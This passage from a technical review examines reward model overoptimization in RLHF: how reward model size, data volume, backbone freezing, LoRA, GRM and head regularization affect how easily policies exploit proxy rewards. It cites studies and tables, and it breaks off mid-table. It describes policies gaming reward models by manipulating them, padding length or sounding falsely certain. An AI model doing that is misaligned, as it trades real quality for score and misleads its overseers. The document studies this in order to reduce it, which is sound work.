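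"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also describes a failure that its formulas leave out, in which a policy actively manipulates the reward model. The paper describes the models of 2022 as too weak to do this and warns that the scaling laws might break down once policies can. Developers now train policies far more capable than a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than any number extrapolated from it.

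### A larger model or more comparisons

Money spent on a larger reward model could instead buy more data. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, proxy reward models of every size did hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that threshold, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The larger ones did not need much less data to reach the threshold, but this finding contradicted other results inside OpenAI and may be a peculiarity of the setup.

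Repeating the same comparisons barely helped. Averaged over model sizes, the validation loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four. A model that gives both responses equal probability has a loss of 0.693. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which takes as many training steps as four passes through 2,000, gave a loss of 0.655.

Gao and colleagues suspected that a reward model's robustness depends only on its validation loss, so a small model trained on plenty of data would be as robust as a large model trained on little data if their losses were equal. A plot of validation loss against the gold score at $n = 1{,}000$ gave what they call weak evidence for this. If they are right, a builder can choose whichever way of lowering the loss is cheaper. But this can hold only among models that are otherwise alike. Two public reward models studied by Kim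 and colleagues had identical accuracy on one benchmark but very different results in best-of-64, and they differed in data and backbone as well as size.

For accuracy, Bai and colleagues estimated the exchange rate directly. They fitted reward models, which they call preference models, to crowdworkers' choices between more and less helpful responses, and summarized the results in a formula:

$$A \approx 0.72 + 0.015\,\log\frac{D}{80{,}000} + 0.007\,\log\frac{P}{100\text{ billion}}$$

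Here $A$ is the accuracy, $D$ the number of comparisons and $P$ the number of parameters. Doubling the data improves accuracy about twice as much as doubling the model's size. But the formula describes only one dataset. On comparisons of summaries, accuracy changed abruptly somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and no simple formula fit the results.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons. Their theory treats optimization as choosing among responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

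$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may use, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term limits the gain when there is little optimization and the second when there is little data. If $p$ were 0.001, for instance, 100,000 comparisons would support about 5.3 nats of useful optimization, and going further couldn't raise the limit.

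This limit doesn't depend on the reward model's size, because the proof covers every possible way of using the comparisons. But in the theory all rewards are independent, so a comparison carries information only about the two responses in it. A real reward model applies what it learned from one pair to similar responses, and a larger backbone ought to help with this.

Aouad and colleagues tested the theory using a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama as the gold model. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each trained on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. They measured the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ reached on new prompts for any $n$ up to 8,192. At all three sizes, this peak grew roughly linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which accounted for 99% of the variation for the two smaller proxies and 97% for the largest. Plain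 $\log M$ fitted about as well for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, and the square root was clearly better only for the larger two.

Under this law, each doubling of the data adds slightly less to the peak than the one before. Going from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about three quarters as much as going from 600 to 1,200, but it takes 150,000 new comparisons instead of 600. The law also fit noisy labels well for the two smaller proxies. When Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, a third of the labels changed, but the fits for these proxies were still 95–96%. They did not repeat this test with the largest proxy.

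These results establish that the law has the same shape at three sizes. They are weaker evidence about the advantage of size itself. Aouad and colleagues plot the curve for each proxy and tabulate how well it fits, but they don't tabulate its slope or height, and their statistical tests compare formulas rather than proxies.

The content of the comparisons matters as well as their number. In experiments on mathematics problems, *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) got better reward models by spreading the same amount of data over more prompts than by collecting more responses to each prompt. A larger backbone may also help little if the data has too little variety. In *SoliReward* (2025), reward models for generated video improved a lot between 1 and 8 billion parameters but little between 8 and 14 billion. On unfamiliar kinds of video, the largest model even separated good examples from bad ones by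 a smaller margin, possibly because it had overfitted a dataset too small for it. This evidence concerns accuracy and score margins, not optimization against the reward model.

### The size of the policy

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy and found almost no difference in overoptimization, although a larger policy might be expected to find a reward model's weaknesses faster. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but the gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

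They offer a tentative explanation. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is mathematically similar to updating a prior belief using evidence, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A larger policy is a better prior because it imitates human writing more accurately, but the reward model provides the same evidence, with the same errors.

Two sizes are too few to establish a rule, and later results are mixed. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories with language models as judges, and found that larger judges could be worth using even when they were already larger than the policy. When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, the quality of an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near training step 130, while that of a policy half the size peaked near step 320. This need not contradict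 the earlier finding, because Gao and colleagues compared peaks by KL divergence, and a larger policy could move further from its starting point in each step. In their experiments, however, the larger policy had moved less far after the same number of steps.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites an experiment that suggests the opposite, in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion. That experiment used direct alignment, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy also serves as an implicit reward model, so enlarging one enlarges the other. The result fits the idea that a larger reward model is harder to exploit at least as well as it fits any claim about policies.

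A stronger policy doesn't necessarily require a larger reward model, at least within the narrow range of policy sizes that researchers have tested. This may not hold for a policy a hundred times larger.

### Reward models trained on human choices

Gao and colleagues used the same GPT-3 architecture for all their proxies and the gold model, and the largest proxy was half the gold model's size. Part of the advantage of larger proxies may therefore have come from their closer resemblance to the gold model rather than from better predictions of what people want. Training reward models on human choices avoids this problem, but someone still has to measure true quality.

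Bai and colleagues did so by splitting their human comparisons into two halves and training separate preference models on each, in seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They used PPO to optimize policies against the models from one half (the training models) and scored the results with the models from the other half (the test models). In one set of runs, they trained policies of all seven sizes against the 52-billion-parameter model. In the other, they trained each policy against a preference model of its own size.

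The two scores agreed at first. With the 52-billion-parameter models, they stayed close up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the preference model used for training scored the policy higher than the test model did, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit the training model. Comparing the two sets of runs separates the effect of the reward model's size from that of the policy's size. Policies trained against smaller preference models eventually scored poorly on the largest test model, and Bai and colleagues conclude that larger preference models are more robust.

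This is supporting evidence rather than proof, for several reasons. The training and test models may make the same errors, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. A test model with 52 billion parameters may also share more errors with a training model of its own size than with a small one, which would make the large training model look better than it is. Language models with 52 billion parameters wrote almost all the responses in the data, so small policies produced responses unlike those that any of the preference models had been trained on, and some runs with small policies became unstable. The responses in these experiments were also very short, at 32 tokens or fewer.

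Even the largest model was easy to fool. On a test written by people, it strongly favoured a confident explanation of US presidential elections that contained wrong figures over an honest admission of not knowing. Crowdworkers' comparisons of successive versions of the final policy also showed much less improvement than the preference model had predicted. This was partly because the policy had exploited the score, but much of the shortfall arose because the crowdworkers' conversations differed from the training prompts.

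*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trained reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. NVIDIA fitted four reward models to the same 82,000 comparisons, using Qwen2.5 backbones with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Accuracy on RewardBench rose with each increase in size, from 92.0% to 95.2%. The smaller reward models responded more to the style of an answer and less to its overall quality.

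The difference persisted after reinforcement learning. The developers tested the policies on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, with and without a correction for style. The correction lowered scores more for policies trained against the smaller reward models, so more of their apparent improvement was stylistic. Responses also grew longer during training against the 7-billion-parameter model, while their length stayed stable with the 72-billion-parameter model. The developers chose the largest model, which was five to nine times the size of the policies it would train. They didn't need a KL penalty or any other change to its scores except a penalty for mixing languages.

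This is probably the most useful evidence for someone building a reward model today, because it comes from real training with modern backbones. But it has no gold curve, so it can't show the KL divergence at which each reward model fails.

### Why size does not order models from different families

The NVIDIA developers also tried a newer backbone, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters. In the better of its two modes, it scored 91.7%, below Qwen2.5 of the same size and slightly below Qwen2.5 of half the size. The NVIDIA developers suspect that Qwen3's makers had optimized it for mathematics and code at the expense of general human preferences. Differences between backbones can therefore cancel out the benefit of doubling the size.

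*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) provides a wider comparison. It introduces RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 response pairs, alongside a method for editing a reward model's head. Each pair has one sound response and one with a flaw that might earn it an undeserved high score. The pairs cover 13 patterns. Eight come from law, policy and compliance, and include invented court cases, missing parts of a legal test, and conclusions without necessary caveats. The other five come from an existing general-purpose benchmark, and include answers to a slightly different question.

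For the professional pairs, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and sound answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to introduce a single flaw while keeping the length and structure, and three law students reviewed the results. The flawed answers were on average only 1% longer, so a reward model could gain little by favouring length. Liu and colleagues scored eight public reward models on the 967 pairs they had set aside for testing:

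| Reward model | Parameters | Pairs ranked correctly | Result on weakest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6B | 67.5% | 33.9% |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8B | 70.0% | 45.7% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 74.2% | 21.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 82.8% | 65.7% |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 71.0% | 43.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8B | 84.1% | 60.9% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8B | 71.8% | 40.0% |
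| InternLM2-reward | 20B | 79.9% | 61.4% |

The largest model came third, behind Skywork models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Against each of the two, it does better on six patterns, worse on five and equally well on two, which contradicts Liu and colleagues' statement that it does worse than such smaller models on most patterns. Its average is lower because of the 226 pairs in which the flawed response answers a different question or instruction. On the other 741 pairs, it ranks 84.1% correctly, compared with 83.1% for the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model and 81.5% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The order of the top three models therefore depends on how many pairs of each kind the benchmark contains.

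The larger InternLM2 model in the table is eleven times the size of the smaller one and scored 10 percentage points higher. The two models with 8 billion parameters, both built on versions of Llama 3, differed by 12 points. Training data and method therefore made at least as much difference as a large change in size. The larger InternLM2 model also did worse than the smaller one when the flawed answer contained irrelevant extra citations, ranking 79% of those pairs correctly, compared with 96%.

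The last column may matter more for exploitation than the average, because an optimizer can exploit a single weakness. The GRM model ranks three quarters of all pairs correctly, but when the flawed answer had only lost its caveats, the model scored it higher 79% of the time. A policy trained against such a model might well learn to sound certain.

All of this is consistent with the trend Gao and colleagues found. Their proxies differed only in size, whereas public reward models also differ in pretraining, the number and quality of comparisons, who or what labelled them, and the training recipe. Each of these can shift $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for a whole family. If one family starts from a much higher $\beta$, its largest model can still be easier to exploit than another family's smallest, even though size helps in both.

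The two kinds of evidence also measure different things. RewardHackBench tests whether a reward model ranks fixed pairs correctly, and Liu and colleagues trained no policy against any of the eight models. People thought of the flaws in these pairs and a language model wrote them, but a policy under optimization may find quite different flaws.

Even within one family, larger reward models are not always more resistant to deliberate attacks. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports attacks on three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and attacks that insert sentences into a text succeeded more often on larger models. An attacker searches for a flaw in one text at a time, whereas a policy in training has to raise its average score over thousands of prompts, so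 a larger reward model could be safer to train against even if it is no more resistant to attacks.

Someone training a reward model from scratch could therefore start by comparing small versions of several backbones, optimizing against each and tracking a gold score. Enlarging the best one is then likely to help if there are enough varied preference comparisons to train it. For someone choosing among existing reward models, parameter count is a poor guide, and a best-of-n test on the intended prompts would be much more informative.

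## Training the whole backbone or only part of it

After choosing a backbone, a builder decides how many of its weights to train on the comparisons. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in gold score to responses unlike the reward model's training data. A reward model's accuracy on such responses may depend on how much of what the backbone learned in pretraining it retains, and that amount differs between training methods.

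### The options and their sizes

The cheapest option is to freeze the backbone and train only the head. A builder can also freeze the lower layers and train the upper ones together with the head, or train everything. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a trainable correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 4,096 × 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, $B$ is 4,096 × 32 and $A$ is 32 × 4,096, so together they hold 262,144 numbers, 1.6% as many. The table gives the counts for a backbone with the dimensions of Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional hidden states. The counts exclude the output layer that the reward head replaces.

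| Trained part | Trainable parameters | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 4,097 | 0.00005% |
| Head with a hidden layer of 1,024 units | 4.2 million | 0.06% |
| Rank-32 LoRA on every matrix in every layer, plus linear head | 84 million | 1.1% |
| Top 8 layers, plus linear head | 1.7 billion | 23% |
| Everything | 7.5 billion | 100% |

The number of trained parameters is a poor guide to how much the model can change. LoRA trains about 1% of the parameters, but it adjusts every layer, so it can change the hidden state of any response. Training only the head leaves all the hidden states as they were.

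Because a frozen backbone's hidden states for a given text never change, a builder can compute them once and store them. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) reports that training and evaluating a small decision-tree model on stored vectors took 8 seconds on a CPU, with 10,000 training samples and 4,000 test samples. A reward model built on GPT-2 took more than two hours on a CPU and 879 seconds on a GPU. Storing the vectors saves time in experiments with the reward model, but during policy training every new response still has to pass through the whole backbone.

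### How full training can distort pretrained features

The main argument for freezing comes from image classification. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed a simple network in which a matrix $B$ turns an input $x$ into features and a head $v$ turns the features into a prediction, $v^\top Bx$. If the correct answer is $y$ and the loss is the squared error, one training example changes the feature matrix in proportion to

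$$(y - v^\top Bx)\; v\, x^\top.$$

The first factor is the error, which is usually large at the start because the head's weights are random. The second is the head, which sets the direction in which the features move, so that direction is also random at first. The third is the input $x$, so the update changes the features only of inputs that overlap with $x$. Training therefore moves the features of the training inputs but leaves those of very different inputs unchanged. The head, which is learning at the same time, adapts to the moved features and then scores inputs with unmoved features incorrectly.

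A small example shows how this could make a reward model exploitable. Suppose true quality is accuracy plus detail, and pretraining has produced a single feature equal to their sum. The correct head weight is then 1. Suppose the head's weight starts at 2, and the model learns from differences in quality between responses that differ only in accuracy. With a frozen backbone, training lowers the weight to 1, and the model scores every response correctly.

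With full training in very small steps, the head's weight falls only to 1.82, because the feature's weight on accuracy also falls, from 1 to 0.55. Their product is 1, so the model still scores accuracy correctly. But nothing in the training data changed the feature's weight on detail, which is still 1, so each unit of detail adds 1.82 to the score. A policy could give up one unit of accuracy for 0.6 units of detail and earn a higher score for a worse response. The model's accuracy on held-out pairs like those in the training data would not reveal this problem.

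Kumar and colleagues prove that, as the pretrained features approach perfection, the error of head-only training on unfamiliar inputs becomes negligible compared with that of full training. This holds throughout training, so stopping early doesn't solve the problem, but starting with a better head does. In the example, training the head alone first would bring its weight to 1. Unfreezing the backbone afterwards would change nothing because no error would remain.

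They tested all three methods on real image classifiers, using six datasets for familiar images and ten for unfamiliar ones, such as photographs for a model trained on sketches:

| Training method | Average accuracy, familiar images | Average accuracy, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

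Full training outperformed head-only training on two of the ten unfamiliar sets, both designed to resemble the training images closely. It could also do better when the pretrained features were poorer. Measurements of how features move during training only partly match the theory. On one dataset, full training moved the features of unfamiliar images by an average distance of 0.0167, almost as far as those of familiar images (0.0188), whereas in the theory's simple network the features of sufficiently different inputs don't move at all. Training the head first cut the movement for familiar images to 0.0011.

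### When fixed features are not enough

Kumar and colleagues also prove that full training does better on familiar inputs when the pretrained features are imperfect, because no head can recover a distinction that the features leave out. This is a serious concern for reward models. Backbones are pretrained to predict text, and the features useful for that may not separate a sound argument from one that is merely convincing. If two such responses have nearly the same hidden state, a frozen reward model with an ordinary head will score them nearly the same, so a policy can write whichever is easier.

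How much useful information a model's hidden states contain seems to depend on the task. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) found that a linear function of a model's hidden states can predict whether its reasoning is correct. In *Q-Probe*, Li, Jelassi and colleagues (2024) used a linear function of a language model's embeddings to choose among its candidate answers, which worked better than fine-tuning the model when data was limited. But in *OR Else*, the head on a frozen 1-billion-parameter Llama backbone ordered only 60–61% of pairs correctly, even on the 8,000 comparisons it was trained on. The hidden states may lack the needed information, or three passes through the data may have been too few.

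In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) built reward models that judge text about images by training a linear head on frozen Qwen3-VL backbones. On 15,000 curated preference pairs, unfreezing the backbone raised benchmark accuracy by 11 points, to 61.3%. On synthetic pairs, training only the head did as well as training the whole model. They made most of these pairs by editing captions, for example by changing "red fence" to "blue fence". Plausibly, the backbone already represents the fence's colour in a form that a linear head can use, but not the mixture of qualities that decides a curated preference. They also found the most useful features several layers below the top. In one test, moving the head down from the last layer added 5.8 points, so a weak result from the final hidden state doesn't prove that the backbone lacks the information.

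Li and colleagues' results also show that freezing the backbone does not prevent a reward model from learning shortcuts. They first trained a head to prefer human captions to the policy's own captions of the same images, but the two kinds differed in length and style as well as accuracy. The resulting reward model scored 36% on the benchmark, below chance, and chose captions with more invented content in every best-of-n test. They then retrained the head on the policy's own captions, which automatic checks had labelled for accuracy. Selecting captions with the new head reduced a measure of invented objects by 5.1 points relative to the policy's ordinary output, although the head scored lower on every reward benchmark. The backbone stayed frozen throughout these optimization tests, and the choice of training pairs determined whether optimization helped or did harm.

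### The amount of preference data

Feature distortion should matter most when comparisons are scarce, because a small dataset covers fewer kinds of response. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested this on text. It compared a frozen backbone, a trained backbone and its own method, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), which trains the backbone with an additional loss. In the table below, the first accuracy column is for held-out pairs from the same collection as the training data. The other two are for unfamiliar data from HHH-Alignment, which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which records human judgements of chatbot answers.

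| Comparisons | Backbone | Familiar pairs | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | Trained | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Trained | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | Trained | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
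| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

With 8,000 comparisons, the trained model did better than the frozen one on familiar pairs and worse on HHH-Alignment, as feature distortion predicts. Yang and colleagues attribute the result to this distortion, and add that a large enough dataset can offset the damage and let the trained model overtake the frozen one. In their data, this had happened by 40,000 comparisons. The frozen model gained less than 2 points on familiar pairs from fifty times as much data, so its features probably held it back, rather than a shortage of examples.

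The evidence for freezing the backbone is weak even at 8,000 comparisons. The frozen model led by 3.7 points on HHH-Alignment but was level with the trained one on MT-Bench. Its head also had a hidden layer, while the trained model's head was linear, so the experiment changed two things at once. The trained backbone was probably tuned with LoRA rather than in full, since Yang and colleagues used rank-32 LoRA in their main experiments and don't describe a different method for this one. All the figures in the table measure accuracy, and none comes from optimizing a policy against the reward model.

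### Preserving the ability to write

GRM is a compromise between freezing the backbone and training it freely. An ordinary reward model discards the layer that predicts the next token. GRM keeps it alongside the reward head, so that both read the same hidden states, and trains them with a combined loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(c\,\log \pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)\bigr)$$

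The first term is the usual loss on comparisons. The quantity $\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)$ in the second term is the probability that the language model gives to the chosen response, so the loss falls as that response becomes more probable. By default, $\lambda$ is 0.01 and $c$ is 0.1. The text loss still matters despite the small $\lambda$. If the log-probability of a long response is −200, the text loss is about 20 and contributes 0.2 to the total, compared with roughly 0.69 from the comparison loss at the start of training. The backbone can still adapt to preferences, but the text loss rises if it discards information that it needs for generating text.

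Yang and colleagues derived the extra term by imagining an adversarial policy that raises the reward model's score as far as a KL penalty allows, then penalizing the reward model for the result. With an assumption about the zero point of the scores, this second penalty yields a term that makes chosen responses more probable under the adversarial policy, which the reward model itself determines. GRM instead takes the probabilities from a separate output layer, so the derivation motivates the method but does not guarantee that it resists exploitation.

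The text loss may do more than preserve pretrained features. Learning to write good answers may also help the model judge them. Yang and colleagues tested the text loss on web pages, books and scientific papers instead of chosen responses. With 40,000 comparisons, this raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 70.3% to 74.5%, only half the improvement that chosen responses gave. On MT-Bench, the two versions did equally well.

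Yang and colleagues also compared GRM with an ordinary reward model under optimization, which they did not do for the frozen backbone. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label 20,000 comparisons, trained proxies with 2 and 7 billion parameters on them, and optimized a 2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. Best-of-n sampling went up to $n = 405$, or 5 nats. With the ordinary 7-billion-parameter proxy, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score levelled off and then fell beyond about 4 nats. With GRM, the gold score rose throughout, gaining about 1.5 points, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary proxy.

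The gap between GRM and the ordinary proxies was wider under PPO without a KL penalty. When policies were trained against the ordinary proxies, the gold score began to fall early in training while the proxy score rose. With GRM, both scores rose over the single pass through the data. GPT-4o compared responses from the resulting policies on 100 prompts and preferred the GRM-trained policy 68% of the time with the smaller reward model and 73% with the larger one. The policies trained against ordinary proxies won 27% and 21% of the comparisons, and the rest were ties. When Yang and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels, GRM still reached a gold score gain above 1 without a significant decline.

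This is the best evidence that how the backbone is trained affects exploitability. The heads also differed, but that is unlikely to explain the result, because GRM models with linear heads also beat the ordinary model in most of the RewardBench comparisons. The optimization was fairly mild, though, and a curve that is still rising at 5 nats may peak at 8. The extra loss also doesn't remove every weakness, since the public GRM model in RewardHackBench usually preferred answers with necessary caveats removed.

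### Training some layers or only adapters

Researchers who freeze only the lower layers assume that these hold general knowledge of language, while the upper layers are more specific to a task. Pan (2025) used this approach in *Tiny Reward Models* to train TinyRM, a family of reward models with 150 or 400 million parameters. Each model reads two responses together and fills in a blank with the number of the better one. Pan trained separate models for chat, reasoning and safety, and used an automated search to choose how many layers to freeze. The 400-million-parameter models scored 91.2% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, slightly above a reward model with 70 billion parameters, but only 78.8% on chat, where the larger model scored 89.7%. The comparison somewhat favours TinyRM, which sees both responses at once, because the standard test requires reward models to score each response separately.

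The search found no consistent answer to how many layers to freeze. For chat, the selected settings froze 26 of the larger model's 28 layers but only 2 of the smaller model's 22. For reasoning, they froze 12 layers in the larger model and 17 in the smaller one. The reasoning models also used a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of weights separately, which Pan reports worked much better for reasoning than ordinary training. Pan did not test these ingredients separately, so the contribution of freezing is unknown. Pan also measured only accuracy and did not train a policy against these models.

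LoRA has stronger support from related tasks. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that full fine-tuning for safety made language models worse at reasoning, while LoRA achieved similar safety and kept their reasoning close to its original level. If the same holds for reward models, LoRA would partly protect pretrained features without GRM's extra loss. It also lets several reward models share one backbone, which reduces the memory an ensemble needs.

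However, LoRA is sensitive to its settings. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared it with full training for recognizing unsafe prompts, using 15 training runs of each. The first test was inconclusive. With better learning rates, LoRA scored 84.45% and full training 84.07%, and the spread between LoRA runs shrank to a third of its earlier size. If a comparison of reward models used the same learning rate for both methods, LoRA could easily look weak just because it was badly tuned.

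### Updating only the head during policy training

Freezing is also useful after the reward model has been trained. As the policy changes, it writes responses that the reward model has never seen, but retraining the whole reward model at every step takes a lot of compute. R2M, which Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, updates only a small part of it. R2M starts from a reward model already trained on preferences and freezes the language model inside. The hidden states therefore already reflect preference training, which weakens the main argument against fixed features.

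R2M adds a module that combines the reward model's last hidden state with the hidden states that the policy computes for the same response. The score initially relies on the reward model's own hidden state, whose share then falls gradually to a minimum of 60% or 70%. Because the reward depends on the policy's activations, training could change those activations instead of improving the text. After each policy update, R2M trains the added module and the head, using the highest-scoring response to each prompt as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. An extra loss spreads the scores of responses to the same prompt further apart.

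The reward model produces these labels itself, so they need no annotators, but they could reinforce its mistakes. If it already overrates long answers, it will tend to label the longest one "chosen".

Huang and colleagues tested R2M with reinforcement learning. The table shows their GRPO results for an 8-billion-parameter policy on dialogue, where the win rate is corrected for length, and for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on summaries.

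| Reward model | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Fixed during policy training | 29.5% | 75.2% |
| Fully trained further beforehand, then fixed | 31.5% | 66.3% |
| Head updated during policy training | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| R2M | 35.6% | 81.0% |

R2M did best on both tasks. Updating the head without the policy's hidden states did about as well as further full training, and on summaries both did worse than leaving the reward model unchanged. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because the full training was done beforehand on preference labels, while the head learned from the reward model's own scores as the policy changed.

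Huang and colleagues conclude that R2M allows larger changes to the policy without overoptimization. Their results come from real optimization, but they are win rates from finished policies. The higher win rates support the claim that R2M allows larger changes. Without a gold curve, though, we can't tell whether the policy had already passed its peak.

### The untested comparison

A short literature search found no study that plots overoptimization curves for frozen and trained versions of the same reward model. Yang and colleagues came closest, but they left the frozen model out of both their best-of-n and PPO experiments.

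A simple experiment could compare the training methods directly. A researcher would give four proxies the same backbone, head shape and gold-labelled comparisons, and train each one differently: only the head, with LoRA, all the weights, or the head first and then all the weights. Best-of-n sampling would then give directly comparable curves. The experiment should use at least two dataset sizes, because the ranking of the frozen and trained models on HHH-Alignment reversed between 8,000 and 40,000 comparisons.

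For now, a builder with tens of thousands of comparisons or more has little reason to keep the backbone frozen. GRM's text loss is the only one of these training methods supported by gold-score curves. With only a few thousand comparisons, training the head before unfreezing the rest is a precaution that takes little extra effort, although the evidence for it comes from image classifiers.

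## Designing the head that produces the score

Whichever weights a builder trains, the head determines how the hidden state becomes a score. The usual choice is the weighted sum $r = w \cdot h + b$. The constant $b$ cancels out of every comparison, and the rest depends on three quantities:

$$w \cdot h = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\psi$$

Here $\|w\|$ and $\|h\|$ are the lengths, or norms, of the two vectors, and $\psi$ is the angle between them. A hidden state can score high because it points in nearly the same direction as $w$ or because it is long. If $\|w\|$ is 1 and $\cos\psi$ is 0.1, a hidden state with a norm of 50 scores 5 and one with a norm of 100 scores 10, although both point in the same direction. The formula has no upper limit, so moving the hidden state further along $w$ always raises the score. Backbones such as Llama do limit the norm by rescaling the hidden state just before the head,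 but training can raise that limit.

### Hidden states that grow during training

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, argue that the spread of these norms is the main reason reward models fail on unfamiliar data. They trace it to the Bradley-Terry loss, which never reaches zero. However well the model already orders a pair, widening the gap $\Delta r$ between the two scores lowers the loss a little more. The slopes of the loss are

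$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_{\text{chosen}}} = -\sigma(-\Delta r)\,w, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_{\text{rejected}}} = \sigma(-\Delta r)\,w,$$

so each update pushes the chosen response's hidden state along $w$ and the rejected one's equally far the other way. The norm of $w$ starts near 1 and stays there, which means that wider gaps have to come from the hidden states. During training, the average distance between chosen and rejected hidden states grew, and so did its spread, with a lengthening tail of very large values.

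To counter this, Hong and colleagues keep the linear head and add a penalty, which they call batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR):

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\bigl(r_{i,\text{chosen}} + r_{i,\text{rejected}}\bigr)\right)^2$$

Here $B$ is the number of pairs in a training batch, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, which is the square of the batch's average score. If a batch has two pairs, one with scores of 3 and 1 and the other with scores of 2 and 0, the average is 1.5 and the penalty is 2.25. Subtracting 1.5 from every score removes the penalty without changing the gap within either pair.

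BSR penalizes the square of the batch's average score, so its gradient is proportional to that average and is the same for every response in the batch. The paper instead gives a gradient proportional to each response's own score and explains BSR as a restraint on individual extreme scores, which doesn't follow from the formula. A pair with scores of 50 and −50, for example, incurs no penalty. Over many random batches, the expected penalty is $\mu^2 + \mathrm{Var}(m)/B$, where $m$ is the average score of a pair and $\mu$ is the mean of $m$. BSR therefore discourages some prompts from getting much higher scores than others, which the Bradley-Terry loss permits, but it doesn't directly limit the gap within a pair. The norms varied much less with BSR in the experiments, so the method may well work, though probably not quite for the reason the paper gives.

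To test it, Hong and colleagues trained reward models on labels from a gold model, then used Kendall's τ to measure how well their rankings matched the gold model's. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The ordinary model scored 0.705 on new prompts, but only 0.587 when the responses also came from language models absent from the training data. BSR gave the best agreement in all four tests, which covered each combination of familiar or new prompts with responses from familiar or new models. A loss that pushes the scores further apart did worse than the ordinary one, which is consistent with their explanation. But a loss that removed the scores' magnitude through normalization also did worse, so the norm seems to carry some useful information.

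They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against 3-billion-parameter reward models. The gold score stagnated in the second half of training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with BSR. This is evidence from actual optimization, but it covers only one policy size, and the gold score with the ordinary model stalled rather than collapsed.

The largest test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama backbone and RM-Bench, a benchmark that sorts its comparisons by difficulty. The hard ones contain subtle differences.

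| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
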